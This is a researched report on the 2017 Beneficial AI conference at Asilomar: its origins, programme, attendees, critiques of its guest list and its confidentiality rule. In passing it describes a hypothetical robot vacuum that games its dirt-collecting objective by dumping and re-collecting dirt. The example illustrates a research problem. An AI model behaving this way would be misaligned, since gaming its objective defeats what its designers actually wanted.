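# The Beneficial AI 2017 conference at Asilomar: participants, programme and format

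## What the conference was and why it was held

Beneficial AI 2017 was an invitation-only conference on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, ran it in January 2017 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, on the California coast south of San Francisco. The guests were AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers, philosophers and business leaders. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts attendance at 146. The event began with a two-day grant workshop, where researchers whose projects FLI had funded presented their work. The main conference, which was larger, followed and lasted two and a half days. The event is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines for AI research and use that the participants debated there and FLI published soon afterwards.

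Five people founded FLI in 2014, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, who was its president at the time of the conference. They wanted to reduce the largest dangers from new technology, and the institute has worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. It started small and, according to Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, was run entirely by volunteers in 2015. For the 2017 meeting, Tegmark served on a seven-member scientific organising committee with the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson and five computer scientists: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), FLI's page for the event, lists the sponsors as Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center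 for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and the Open Philanthropy Project.

### What the Puerto Rico meeting had led to

The organisers saw the 2017 conference as a sequel to FLI's first, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal of that first conference was to identify promising research directions that would help people get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. In a passage from his book *Life 3.0*, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide of the same name, Tegmark wrote that the aim was to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". Researchers had been arguing about how worried to be, and FLI wanted them to agree on projects that could start immediately.

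A short, mild open letter came first. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) stated that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge. It recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, stating that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". By the end of the Puerto Rico meeting essentially everyone there had signed, according to FLI's review of the year, and more than 8,000 people had signed by early 2016. They included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. After the 2017 conference, FLI's *January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also credited the Puerto Rico meeting with a second letter, on autonomous weapons, but FLI published that letter separately in the summer of 2015.

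With the letter went a longer document of the same title, which gave the signatories something definite to endorse. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part runs from forecasts of the labour market to liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. It also contains four engineering problems:

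- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do something unwanted;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

Validity is the least obvious of these, and the document illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the designer tells the robot to collect as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will dump and collect the same dirt forever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend is now called technical AI safety.

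The long-term part concerns systems that could learn as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. One long-term problem is how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times.

At the close of the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk, who had spoken there, announced a gift of $10 million for a worldwide research programme. In the public announcement of 15 January 2015, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he linked the gift to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Applications opened on 22 January, according to FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015).

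Three different sums are quoted for this programme. Musk pledged $10 million. FLI capped the first round of grants from that gift at $6 million and held back the remaining $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising later. FLI actually awarded about $7 million in that round, to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants, according to the announcement of 1 July 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Open Philanthropy made up the difference, adding $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded. Its money also let FLI back projects lasting only one or two years and still spend all of Musk's $6 million, which had to go out in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years.

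Most of the projects were due to start by September 2015, so a grant workshop made sense in January 2017, when many of the teams had more than a year's work to show. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman said the highlight of the event was how far AI safety research had come since Puerto Rico, and that he was excited to see serious technical work in the workshop programme.

### A shared vision, "should it exist"

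FLI held the main conference for a different purpose, "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist" (*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). The doubt about whether a shared vision existed was reasonable, because one is much harder to reach than a list of research topics.

A research list can cover many concerns, so someone who cares about the liability of car makers and someone who cares about self-improving machines can both sign it without endorsing each other's fears. Russell and colleagues wrote their document to make this easy. They described its contents as examples and warned that the list was not complete. They also did not ask readers to believe that human-level AI was near, or even likely. The chance only had to be more than negligible, just as a small risk of fire justifies a modest sum for home insurance. A researcher who put the chance at 2%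 and one who put it at 80% could therefore agree to fund the same work.

A shared vision needs statements that everyone can accept. These statements concern ends: who should gain from AI, what nobody should build, and how seriously to take superintelligence. Large differences in forecasts make agreement on such matters harder. The computer scientist Dan Weld, who was at Asilomar, gave an example in an interview that FLI excerpted alongside the principles. Weld agreed with the principle that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. But it bothered Weld because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and Weld thought that worry a distraction from job losses and terrorism. People can endorse the same principle and still want quite different things done about it.

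To find out how much agreement there was, FLI drew up a list of candidate principles before the meeting and revised it after surveying those who were coming. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the principles, and the organisers then asked everyone which versions they supported. Only statements with the support of at least 90% went into the final list. Any single principle could miss this high threshold, but the organisers were free to reword or drop those that lacked support. The process was therefore always likely to produce some list, though its length and boldness were uncertain.

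In its *2017 Annual Report*, FLI described the purpose with less doubt, saying that a key goal had been to formulate principles on which researchers, social scientists, industry leaders and laypeople could agree. In the same report, Tegmark said the 2015 letter had discussed keeping AI beneficial only "in vague terms", whereas the principles had "real teeth" because they mentioned superintelligence and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe) and leading researchers still signed them. The principles are not binding, but Tegmark's point was about what respectable scientists were prepared to say in public, which had changed since 2015.

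The invitation was broader still. Scott Alexander, a blogger with no background in programming, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that the organisers had described an effort to bring together people from many fields to discuss risks from unemployment to drones to superintelligence. Alexander found that the conference was partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". Prominent researchers heard their peers call for an end to the taboo on the subject, and heard the applause. Alexander thought this created common knowledge that everyone considered the research valuable, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Alexander meant this more or less as praise, but it is also a fair objection to the official purpose, because a meeting that looks for a consensus in front of the people concerned will create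 some of that consensus itself. Tegmark's description of the conference as a milestone in "mainstreaming" AGI safety fits Alexander's reading better than it fits the neutral word "discern".

### The precedent of 1975

Scientists already knew the name Asilomar from a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists had learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some of them feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts what followed. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed to insert genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Alarm at the proposal led to a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 and, in 1974, to an open letter in which a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on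 such research. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to decide whether and how to lift the moratorium. According to an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they graded experiments by risk, kept a few kinds off-limits and allowed the rest with suitable physical and biological barriers. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of funding. Many people came to see the meeting as the first time that science had regulated itself. One of its few lay participants recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the name became shorthand for the social responsibility of science. Other fields borrowed the name. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* mentions a five-day meeting on geo-engineering that nearly 200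 experts attended on the same grounds in 2010.

No known statement from the organisers settles whether FLI chose the site because of the 1975 genetics conference. FLI gave no reason for the venue on its event page, in its account of the principles or in its annual report, and mentioned the 1975 meeting in none of them. Quartz's 2023 article *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* says the organisers picked the place deliberately because of the geneticists, but cites no source. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI drew on the earlier model, and their evidence is the similarity between the two events: a closed meeting of experts, a set of guiding principles and eventually, in 2023, a call for a pause. People close to FLI did know about the 1975 conference. Katja Grace, a researcher who spoke at the grant workshop, had written a long study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research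 Institute. Tegmark and the others, who went on to name their principles after Asilomar, probably noticed the parallel too. But a secluded conference ground within driving distance of San Francisco would have suited them anyway.

The AI conference resembled the 1975 meeting only in part. The geneticists had stopped a particular class of experiments and had to decide on what terms to resume, whereas the AI researchers had stopped nothing and had no experiments to sort into permitted and forbidden. Critics have long faulted the 1975 meeting for leaving a public question to the scientists concerned, but it did produce rules that a funding agency could enforce, while the AI conference, as Quartz noted, produced only principles.

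### The timetable

Writers date the conference to 3–8 January or 5–8 January 2017, and give its length as five days or two and a half, depending on whether they include the grant workshop held before the main conference. Workshop participants arrived on the afternoon of 3 January, and the main conference opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January. FLI's "2.5-day conference" leaves out the reception and counts only the main conference sessions, which filled 6 and 7 January and the morning of the 8th. Its "five days" are 4–8 January, including the workshop, with the last half-day rounded up.

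The hours below come from the schedule Conn published. Plenary sessions were talks and panels for everyone, while in breakout sessions the participants split into small discussion groups. Value learning, the workshop's first topic, covers methods by which an AI system uses people's behaviour or judgements to infer what they want.

| Date | Morning (9:00–12:00) | Afternoon (13:00–18:00) | Evening |
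|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 Jan | – | Arrival and registration for the workshop | Reception |
| Wed 4 Jan (workshop) | Value learning; panel on whether human-level AI will ever come | Short talks; breakout session; verification and safe self-modification | Dinner |
| Thu 5 Jan (workshop) | Control and uncertainty; panel on what could go wrong with AGI | Two breakout sessions; governance, ethics, education and prediction | Opening reception of the main conference |
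| Fri 6 Jan (conference) | Opening talks on AI, economics and law | Breakout sessions; economics | Dinner |
| Sat 7 Jan (conference) | Creating human-level AI | Breakout sessions; superintelligence | Banquet |
| Sun 8 Jan (conference) | Law, policy and ethics | Departure at 13:00, after lunch | – |

On paper the main conference thus had fifteen hours of plenary sessions and four hours of breakout sessions.

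## Who was invited and who was missing

FLI gave no criteria for the 2017 invitations on its event page or in its annual report, and did not say who made the final decisions. The names nevertheless show that people came to be invited in several ways.

The scientific committee could reach almost anyone senior in computer science. Russell and Norvig had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Horvitz and Selman had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's leading scientific societies. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major research meeting. Brynjolfsson was the only economist among the seven members, and none came from law, philosophy, government or a campaigning organisation.

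The nine local organisers were Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Ariel Conn, Tucker Davey, Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár, Richard Mallah, Lucas Perry and Max Tegmark. Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna and Tegmark had founded FLI with Tallinn, and Conn and Davey wrote for its website.

The people who funded the event also attended it. Musk, Tallinn and Tamas came, as did Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, and Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety. Some guests already depended on these donors. Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Owain Evans, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, held posts or worked in a programme named after Tamas.

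FLI's grants brought in a larger group. The published schedule lists 25 grant winners as speakers at the workshop, and 24 of them are in the group photograph from the first morning of the main conference. So at least roughly one in six guests had received an FLI grant.

The organisers also wanted outsiders. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he tried to decline because he was "totally unqualified", but the organisers insisted. He and his girlfriend shared a car from San Francisco airport with the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, a United Nations chemical weapons inspector and two computer science professors.

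### The head count

The fullest record of attendance is the caption that Conn published under the group photograph, together with a list of people who missed the picture. The caption has 83 entries for the standing row, one of which is a question mark, and 58 for the sitting row. The list adds 16 people, for a total of 157 entries and 156 names.

At least two people are missing from these lists. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Rao Kambhampati, then the president of AAAI, both had places on panels and entries in the participants' booklet. Adding them brings the count to 158 names. The total is 158 if the unidentified person in the standing row is one of these two, and 159 if it is somebody else.

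Horvitz, by contrast, may not have attended, although he was on the committee. Conn did not name him in the schedule or the caption, and the booklet does not list him. The booklet alone is not conclusive, because it also omits Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who is in the photograph.

Other totals are slightly lower than 158. FLI gives 146 for the main conference. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), from IIIM, the Icelandic research institute of guest Kristinn Thórisson, gives 150. Excluding the nine local organisers reduces 158 to 149, so the gap may partly depend on whether staff count as attendees. A few people may also have left after the workshop. Fuxin Li of Oregon State University, for example, spoke there but missed the photograph and had no part in the later programme.

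Blue and Hogan's figure of "over 1000 participants" is wrong. They may have confused the guests with the signatories of the principles, who by FLI's count included 1,273 AI researchers by the end of 2017.

### Fields and employers

The table sorts guests by employer, using FLI's booklet of biographies, which Conn linked to the event page. It covers the 73 people from Anthony Aguirre to Sean Legassick in alphabetical order, just under half of the 158. This is a reasonable sample because surnames have little to do with jobs.

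Each person appears once, under the first current post listed in their biography. University centres that study catastrophic risk or the long-term future of AI are in the row for risk organisations. Laboratories that were non-profits at the time, such as OpenAI, are in the row for AI laboratories and technology companies.

| Main employer in January 2017 | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 26 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Anca Dragan (Berkeley), David Chalmers (New York University) |
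| AI laboratories and technology companies | 19 | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Yann LeCun (Facebook), Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Organisations for AI safety, catastrophic risk or the future of AI | 11 | Nick Bostrom (Future of Humanity Institute), Katja Grace (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
| Other entrepreneurs and investors | 5 | Sam Altman (Y Combinator), Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum) |
| Grant-makers and foundations | 4 | Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy), Nicolas Berggruen (Berggruen Institute) |
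| UN, human rights, disarmament and AI policy bodies | 4 | Irakli Beridze (UN crime and justice research institute), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch) |
| Film, writing and others | 4 | Joseph Gordon-Levitt (actor), Sam Harris (author) |

A little over a third of the sample came from universities, and a third came from laboratories, companies and investors combined. Some participants could have been counted in more than one group. LeCun also held a chair at New York University, and Neil Lawrence was at Amazon on leave from the University of Sheffield. Paul Christiano, counted here as a Berkeley doctoral student, was due to start at OpenAI that month. Altman is counted as an investor, though he had co-founded OpenAI with Musk.

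At least fifteen guests, close to one in ten, worked for Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. Eric Schmidt was its chairman and Larry Page had co-founded Google. Peter Norvig, Ray Kurzweil, Kent Walker, Nancy Chang and Tim Hwang were at Google. Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Krakovna, Verity Harding, Kareem Ayoub and Sean Legassick were at DeepMind, and Jan Leike divided his time between DeepMind and Oxford. IBM, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu each had at least one person there too, so many guests worked for competitors.

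The guests came from a wider range of fields than at an ordinary AI conference. About 30 of the 73 did research or engineering in AI or computing. The others included the economists Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT and Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had a Nobel prize in economics. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, Matt Scherer and Kay Firth-Butterfield came from law. The philosophers included Chalmers, Bostrom, Margaret Boden of Sussex and Huw Price of Cambridge. The cosmologist Martin Rees had founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Price and Tallinn, and all three gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017).

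Far fewer participants came from government and civil society. Jason Matheny came from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and Beridze from the United Nations. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs until 2015 and had since moved to a disarmament centre in Vienna. Goose had helped bring about the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and Anthony Romero led the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Neither the 73 biographies nor the programme lists a trade union or consumer group as an employer, although jobs were a main subject of the conference.

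### Women, and guests from beyond the West

Of the 73 biographies in the booklet, 16 (22%) refer to their subject as "she" or "her". This includes 4 of the about 30 biographies of technical researchers and 12 of the 43 others. The numbers are small, but the economists, policy advisers, philosophers and others seem to have made the meeting somewhat less male than a gathering of computer scientists alone would have been.

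The list was geographically narrow. About 20 of the 73 worked in Europe, 16 of them in Britain, and nearly all the rest worked in the United States or Canada. Only Ramana Kumar, who worked for Australia's public research agency, clearly had a main post elsewhere, though Chalmers held a second post in Canberra. The remaining guests included Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales who was then visiting Berlin, and Yutaka Matsuo of Tokyo University. At least three of the 158 guests therefore had main posts outside Europe and North America. None of the 73 had a current post in China, Russia, India, Africa or Latin America. Andrew Ng worked for Baidu, a Chinese company, but was based in California.

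Alexander wrote that some participants had good connections in their own governments but realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, whose help they might need to defuse an arms race. He ended the passage by asking any Chinese or Russian AI scientists among his readers to get in touch. FLI has since written, on its page *Asilomar AI Principles*, of meetings of experts "from across the globe", which overstates how international the 2017 list was.

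FLI was not unusual in this. In October 2017 the organisers of the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* observed that most initiatives for safe and beneficial AI were still Western and came mainly from English-speaking countries. They held the meeting partly to address this problem.

### The case for the mix

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, defended the guest list in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He joked that a machine travelling back in time to do the most damage to AI safety might choose Asilomar in January 2017. Lin had been to many AI conferences and found this one very different because it had so many leading people from outside technology. He named Sachs and Romero as speakers who did not usually take part in conversations about AI.

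Lin's main argument is that AI safety is only partly a technical problem. He recalled Kurzweil and Harris saying on stage that even a perfect AI system, one that did exactly what its owner wanted, would not solve the problem of owners who wanted bad things. Preventing misuse takes laws, institutions and social norms, in which computer scientists have no special training. As an ethicist who did not follow the technical details closely, Lin also valued hearing them directly from the people doing the work.

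Lin thought the technologists had to attend because they were responsible for what they made. He said many engineers would like to do pure research and leave the consequences to lawyers and ethicists. He thought a division of labour was reasonable up to a point, but that design choices already involve ethical choices. His example was a health app that could not track menstrual periods because the man who programmed it had not thought of them.

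That example also supports the critics' case. The programmer went wrong by not knowing what other people needed, and more conscientious programmers might make the same mistake. The usual remedy is to include the people whose needs are at stake. By that standard, the meeting was likely to overlook some needs, because only about a fifth of the sample were women and almost nobody came from outside the West.

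Gordon-Levitt was a surprising but defensible choice. Most people get their picture of AI from films such as *Ex Machina* and *2001*, so a film-maker who understands the subject can do more to correct that picture than a research paper can. Lin, who had worked with people in military technology for nearly ten years, compared film with the "soft power" that states use to persuade rather than coerce. At the time, Gordon-Levitt was developing an animated series about whether a machine could beat a human at electoral politics. His wife, Tasha McCauley, also attended, and Lin described her as a technologist in her own right.

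There was also a practical reason for having so many invited guests. FLI could not have asked the AI profession to send delegates, because AI was not a profession in the way that medicine and law are. Doctors and lawyers have required training, licences, professional codes and bodies that can speak for them, whereas anyone who can write code can work in AI. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Lin telling Gizmodo that the participants were trying to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". The participants who came closest to being representatives were the officers of scientific societies, such as Kambhampati and his predecessor at AAAI, Thomas Dietterich.

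Another argument for the guest list is that it included companies likely to race each other to develop AI. Under one of the eventual principles, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety, and that promise is worth little unless those companies make it. If the organisers had kept commercial interests out, Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook could not have discussed there how to avoid a race among themselves. For the same reason, the absence of Chinese laboratories was a serious weakness.

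### The case against it

The first prominent objection came from Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, and Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London. In the Guardian on 1 February 2017, they called for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI. Maynard had been a guest and is in the seated row of the photograph, but Stilgoe is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute linked to their article in its annual report as an example of press coverage. That November, it featured both men in a podcast episode, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017).

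On the podcast they argued about technology in general and did not go through the Asilomar guest list, but much of what they said applies to it. Stilgoe claimed that whoever gathers to assess a risk also decides what sort of problem it is, and that scientists tend to frame it as one science can solve. He found it telling that the proposed answer to superintelligence was usually "more AI not less AI", with engineers supplying it and politicians standing aside. He thought that choices about technology are political, so the public should share in them. He also thought that speculative, long-term risks were getting far too much attention, partly because engineers find them interesting.

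Maynard agreed about the balance and saw no sense in spending millions on a hypothetical superintelligence at the expense of biased algorithms and automated decisions. He also described talking with technologists who were worried about where AI was heading but felt sure they could fix the problems without telling anybody. They feared that an alarmed public would restrict their research. Conn, the host, doubted that this fear was well founded. Maynard thought there was some risk but less than researchers believed, since most people hear about a new technology, find it interesting and get on with their lives. He considered genetically modified organisms an unusual exception. He added that if people are going to object, developers should hear it early, while they can still change course.

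The guest list supports part of Stilgoe's argument. Technical researchers were a minority in the sample, so the meeting was not closed to people outside engineering. But the committee that planned the talks consisted mostly of computer scientists, and the speakers were a less varied group than the audience. Conn's schedule for the main conference names 51 speakers and panellists. Nineteen worked at technology companies or AI laboratories, counting OpenAI and the non-profit Allen Institute. Four (Matheny, Beridze, Goose and Romero) came from governments, the UN or rights organisations, and they all sat on the same panel on the last morning.

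Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 meeting more harshly, drawing on the 1975 genetics conference. They object that the 2017 meeting promoted longtermism, shut out the public, and strengthened the industry's hold on the rules for AI. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading concern today, which in practice often means preventing human extinction.

Praise of the 1975 meeting usually leaves out a follow-up that the lawyer and medical ethicist Alexander Capron held in 2000. Many of the original organisers attended, along with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. They concluded that the old model no longer worked, because opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had grown so strong that scientists could not credibly regulate themselves. They also concluded that future meetings would need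 a wider range of people and values. Berg, the 1975 organiser, later wrote that once corporate scientists begin to dominate research "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-government.

FLI followed half of this advice, whether or not it knew of it. It invited philosophers, lawyers and economists, but it also invited the companies and accepted money from people with a stake in the subject. The companies did not have a majority, but a principle needed 90% support, so any 15 of the 146 people at the meeting could have blocked one by withholding theirs. Alphabet had about that many employees there. The representatives of rights groups, governments and the UN were too few to block a principle even together. There is no sign that any company's staff voted together, but whoever drafted the principles had to write something that the laboratories would accept.

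The counts partly support Blue and Hogan on longtermism. Risk organisations employed 11 of the 73 people in the sample, or 15%, though they were a tiny part of AI research. Five of those 11 were grant winners who gave workshop talks, so the workshop partly explains their numbers. But Blue and Hogan go too far in suggesting that the conference was mainly about doomsday. Sachs and Romero did not come to discuss extinction, and economics and law each had long sessions.

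Blue and Hogan's account of who was absent is only partly right. They name six critical scholars of AI who were "conspicuously absent". Five of them, Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble, are not on the list, but the sixth, Meredith Whittaker, is in the photograph, seated between Heather Roff and Tegmark. Blue and Hogan also say that human rights organisations were missing, but Human Rights Watch and the ACLU were both there, and the example they give, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, did not exist until 2021. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who worked on discrimination in data and had co-chaired a White House symposium on the social effects of AI in 2016, spoke on the law panel, so the concerns of people whom AI already harms did have a representative. Blue and Hogan call FLI's constituency "predominantly white" and economically privileged.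 The biographies do not record race, so they cannot confirm the first point, but the second is hard to dispute.

One of Blue and Hogan's objections still stands after these errors are corrected, and inviting people from more professions would not answer it. They take it from the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut, who argued that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong". Experts still decide what the questions are, however many fields they come from, and everybody else learns the answers later. Blue and Hogan do not think consultation alone would fix this, since it can become a ritual that changes nothing. They want stronger regulation, limits on harmful uses and a different distribution of the profits.

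A private research workshop can invite whom it likes and need not resemble the population, but FLI wanted a vision shared by the whole AI community. For that purpose, the lack of anyone from a Chinese university or a laboratory in China was a larger fault than the lack of ordinary citizens. FLI also hoped laypeople would agree, but those at Asilomar were a film star, a well-known blogger and a few others whom the organisers had picked, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would accept.

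### Where some of the participants went next

Several guests gained far more power over AI than they had in January 2017. Amodei was then a research scientist at OpenAI, and Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. By May 2023 Amodei headed Anthropic, Altman headed its rival OpenAI, and Hassabis headed Google DeepMind. All three, along with Bengio, signed a statement published that month by the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority".

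In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). All four had been on the programme at Asilomar, where Hassabis, Musk and Amodei spoke in the same afternoon session on superintelligence.

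## How the discussions were organised and kept private

The main conference alternated between three-hour plenary sessions and two-hour breakout sessions. The opening plenary had only talks, while each of the others combined talks with at least one panel on the same subject.

According to the schedule Conn published, the conference had at least 15 talks and eight panels. It also included an onstage conversation in which Daniel Kahneman discussed what makes people happy. Nearly everyone who gave a talk also sat on a panel, with Erik Brynjolfsson the only clear exception. This gave other participants a chance to challenge what a speaker had said, though sometimes not until the next day.

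Speakers had little time on stage. Sunday morning's two talks and three panels, with 17 panel seats in total, had to fit into 180 minutes. Divided equally, that would have given each speaker or panellist less than ten minutes. The superintelligence session, with three talks and 15 panel seats, allowed little more time per person. The schedule shows no coffee breaks, so people probably had even less time.

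Audience members had to be quick to join a panel discussion. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he had wanted to question a panel about retraining displaced workers as programmers, given that 30–50% of children fail high-school algebra, but the panel had changed topic by the time he found the figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directs readers to a "back-and-forth" with Yann LeCun of Facebook, 22 minutes into the video of Saturday's panel on technical safety. LeCun was not on that panel, so he was presumably speaking from the floor.

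### The time budget

The plenary and breakout sessions together came to 19 working hours. The table adds the meals and the opening reception on Thursday evening.

| Activity | Hours | Share of scheduled time |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary sessions | 15 | 41% |
| Breakout sessions | 4 | 11% |
| Breakfasts and lunches | 7.5 | 21% |
| Reception, dinner and banquet | 10 | 27% |
| Total | 36.5 | 100% |

A guest who went to everything spent more time at meals and receptions (17.5 hours) than in the plenary sessions. Only about a third of the guests appeared on stage, so the others had to do most of their talking at meals and in the breakout sessions. In her interview with Patrick Lin, Conn remarked that most of the participants she had talked to named the people and the conversations as the highlight. Lin agreed. He already knew many of the arguments, but he valued meeting people he had known only online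 or by reputation, and he had since begun to plan projects with some of them.

The breakout sessions were for working on the draft principles. According to the Future of Life Institute, small groups produced detailed comments, several new principles, better wording for some existing ones and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle, which went into the final survey. Both Alexander and Bart Selman remembered these discussions taking place at lunch, so some groups probably started at the lunch tables. The task gave people from different fields something definite to discuss, but the tables went about it very differently. At Alexander's, the moderator explained the moral idea behind each draft and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Elsewhere, some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became emotionally invested in it. Alexander's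 girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He found this hilarious, since he thought most of the drafts were platitudes. A table's comments must have depended partly on its moderator as well as its members.

Superintelligence took up less of the programme than readers might expect from the conference's reputation. It was the declared subject of one of the five plenary sessions, which lasted three hours, or 20% of the plenary time and 16% of the working time. Adding Saturday morning's session on human-level AI doubles the total to six hours, or 40% of the plenary time. This count is generous, because the morning session also covered how to keep AI systems from crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked, which are problems for ordinary software too.

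Human-level AI and safety research also came up before Saturday, in Friday's opening session. Yoshua Bengio gave a talk, whose video FLI titled "Creating Human-Level AI", and Viktoriya Krakovna summed up the grant workshop. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) lists research areas such as value learning, anomaly detection and "robust self-modification", which concerns systems that can safely change themselves. Counting Bengio's and Krakovna's parts of the opening session, human-level AI, superintelligence and safety research took up nearly half of the plenary time. Most of the rest went to economics, law, policy and ethics.

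### The FrieNDA

FLI called its confidentiality rule for the conference the "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement) that stood for an informal promise among friends. The event page mentions the FrieNDA but does not give its terms. Alexander said the policy "discourages" detailed accounts of who said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words. For the Puerto Rico conference, FLI had described a stricter form of the Chatham House Rule, which ordinarily lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it.

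Alexander kept to this in his account, attributing remarks to "an economist at the conference" or "one reinforcement learning expert". Selman did something similar in his interview with Conn. He recalled "someone" at the meeting warning that AI might soon be able to generate a video of a person saying something, and "somebody" describing high-precision cameras that could measure a person's pupils to find out whether they were lying. Selman may have forgotten the names, but the ideas still reached the public while the speakers stayed anonymous, as such a rule is meant to ensure.

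This anonymity offered little protection, since FLI had published the names of nearly all the guests. Alexander identified the moderator of his table only as a Harvard philosophy professor. His readers searched the participants' biographies and, although nobody quite fitted the description, settled on Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who writes about morality. One reader wondered about the reason for the secrecy, since most people at the conference would know who the moderator was anyway.

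Some participants had reason to be careful about remarks that could cause embarrassment. According to Alexander, one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret. People in that position will not think aloud in front of reporters. Privacy also helps with drafting, because people can compromise on wording more easily when outsiders aren't watching. This would have mattered to employees of rival companies, who might otherwise have felt obliged to defend their employers' positions.

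Another reason was distrust of press coverage. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Maynard and Stilgoe, Conn said that the media often made Elon Musk, who she disclosed was a supporter of the institute, sound like a fear-monger. She usually found his remarks more reasonable when she looked them up in full. An organiser who thinks this will naturally prefer complete recordings to quotations. Stilgoe called the media a "convenient target" and wanted people to scrutinise claims like Musk's as they would any political claim. Maynard, who worked a lot with journalists, said that the few times they had misquoted him, it was usually his own fault.

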